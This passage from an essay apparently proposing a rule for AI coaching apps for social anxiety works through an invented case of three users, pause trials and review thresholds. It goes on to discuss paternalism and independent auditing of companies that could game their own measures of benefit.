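In this example, which uses invented numbers, Priya, Daniel and Ruth start using an AI coach for social anxiety in the same week. Each wants an anxiety score of 30 or less on a scale from 0 to 100, and a score of at least 7 out of 10 on an unaided task. They agree that a 10-point fall in anxiety counts as clear improvement. All three volunteer for a pause trial, and the random draw assigns each of them to spend week 11 without the coach.

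| | Priya | Daniel | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety in weeks 0, 6 and 12 | 60, 42, 26 | 62, 59, 61 | 70, 50, 48 |
| Unaided task in weeks 0, 6 and 12 | 3, 6, 8 | 3, 4, 3 | 2, 5, 5 |
| Friends and relatives seen in weeks 0, 6 and 12 | 2, 5, 8 | 4, 3, 2 | 1, 3, 4 |
| Sessions in weeks 1, 6 and 12 | 5, 4, 1 | 4, 7, 10 | 4, 3, 3 |
| Anxiety at the end of the pause | 28 | 69 | 61 |

At the week 6 review, Priya and Ruth have clearly improved, so both continue and the coach begins to gradually reduce its help. Daniel's anxiety has fallen by only 3 points. The coach shows him the scores, the app stops sending him prompts, and they agree that he will try short daily exercises in situations he has been avoiding.

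By week 12, Priya has reached both goals and was fine during the pause. She and the coach write a plan for setbacks, and she finishes the program. Daniel is no better, although he talks to the coach more than ever and would rate it 10 out of 10. The coach tells him that the program hasn't worked, recommends a therapist or a local group, and offers to help him write the first email. He can still use the coach, but the company isn't allowed to encourage him to.

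Ruth's case is the difficult one. Her anxiety fell by only 2 points in the second six weeks, so under clause 2 alone the coach would treat her much like Daniel. But she qualifies for the maintenance exception because she had relapsed twice after stopping earlier treatment and her anxiety rose by 13 points during the pause. She keeps a weekly session, with a review date in six months, and the coach suggests that she also see a clinician, since an AI coach may not be the best source of lasting support.

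Ruth and Daniel both got worse during the pause, so Ruth's decline doesn't prove that she needs maintenance. Comparing them with how they started is more informative. At the end of the pause, Ruth was still 9 points better than in week 0 and had been seeing more people. Daniel was 7 points worse and had been seeing fewer, as one would expect if the coach had left him less able to cope. But he may just have had a terrible week, and one pause isn't enough to tell.

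The rule could give the wrong result for all three. Priya's good scores may come from a quiet month, and she may struggle when she starts a new job in the spring. The follow-up after three months would help only if she answered it. Daniel's father may have died in week 5. Stable scores would then be an achievement, and the coach would be telling a grieving man that he had made no progress. Ruth may now be able to manage alone but be too frightened to try.

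If 200 of 1,000 users need lasting support and reviews misjudge 15% of them, the coach will suggest finishing to 30 people who ought to stay. These mistakes do less harm because users can decline the suggestion, but people with social anxiety are especially likely to agree just to avoid seeming needy. The app should make staying as easy to choose as finishing, and ask again two weeks later.

### Whether the rule is paternalistic

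Most of the rule restricts only the company. Users lose no freedom when the company stops sending messages that plead with them to stay, or when it gives them notice of a change. Daniel can still talk to the coach ten times a week if he wants to.

Clause 3 is more open to the objection, because the coach teaches even when the user might prefer it to do the work. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting users choose whether the assistant carries out a request, thinks it through with them or challenges them. People tend to keep the setting they start with, though, and Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that defaults still steer users. Teaching is a fair default for a coach, because people who sign up for one have asked for help to change. A general chatbot should simply write an email when a user requests one, since that user hasn't asked for such help.

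Even gentle questions become intrusive if they come too often. A lonely man doesn't need to hear every night that he should see his friends. Nguyen and colleagues, who catalogued signs of overreliance, recommend responding to recurring patterns rather than isolated signals. The coach should normally save the subject for a review, and raise it earlier only if the user does or seems to be in danger.

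The rule lets Daniel carry on because the measurements are much too unreliable to justify a compulsory ending, and because he could easily move to a chatbot that follows no rule. Some people will still think it too weak. The case for compulsory limits is stronger for children, and legislators have already set some.

### Companies that judge themselves

Under this rule, the company that profits from continued use also writes the review questions and decides what counts as benefit. Therapists have a similar conflict of interest, but a company has more ways to exploit it. For instance, it could set the threshold for clear improvement at 2 points on Daniel's scale, so that his 3-point fall would count as success.

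Outsiders should therefore control the parts of the process that are easiest to manipulate. An auditor would approve the thresholds before any results came in, draw a random sample from everyone who started using the coach, assign the pauses, and contact people three months after they stopped using it. The company would publish the results, including how many people the auditor couldn't reach. Anderson and colleagues also want companies to disclose what they optimize each mode for and to repeat the tests after every major update.

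An auditor could check much of this without reading private conversations, by using task results and short questionnaires from consenting users. Checking for pleas or withheld answers requires transcripts, which the auditor could get from test accounts that look ordinary to the company.

An auditor that the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. A regulator or an independent body could instead assign auditors and charge companies a fee, and small companies could share a panel of volunteers to keep costs down. No current law requires any of this for adults. A company that adopted the rule voluntarily could drop it once users finished sooner and revenue fell. If it kept advertising the rule after dropping it, it might face a deception claim under consumer law.
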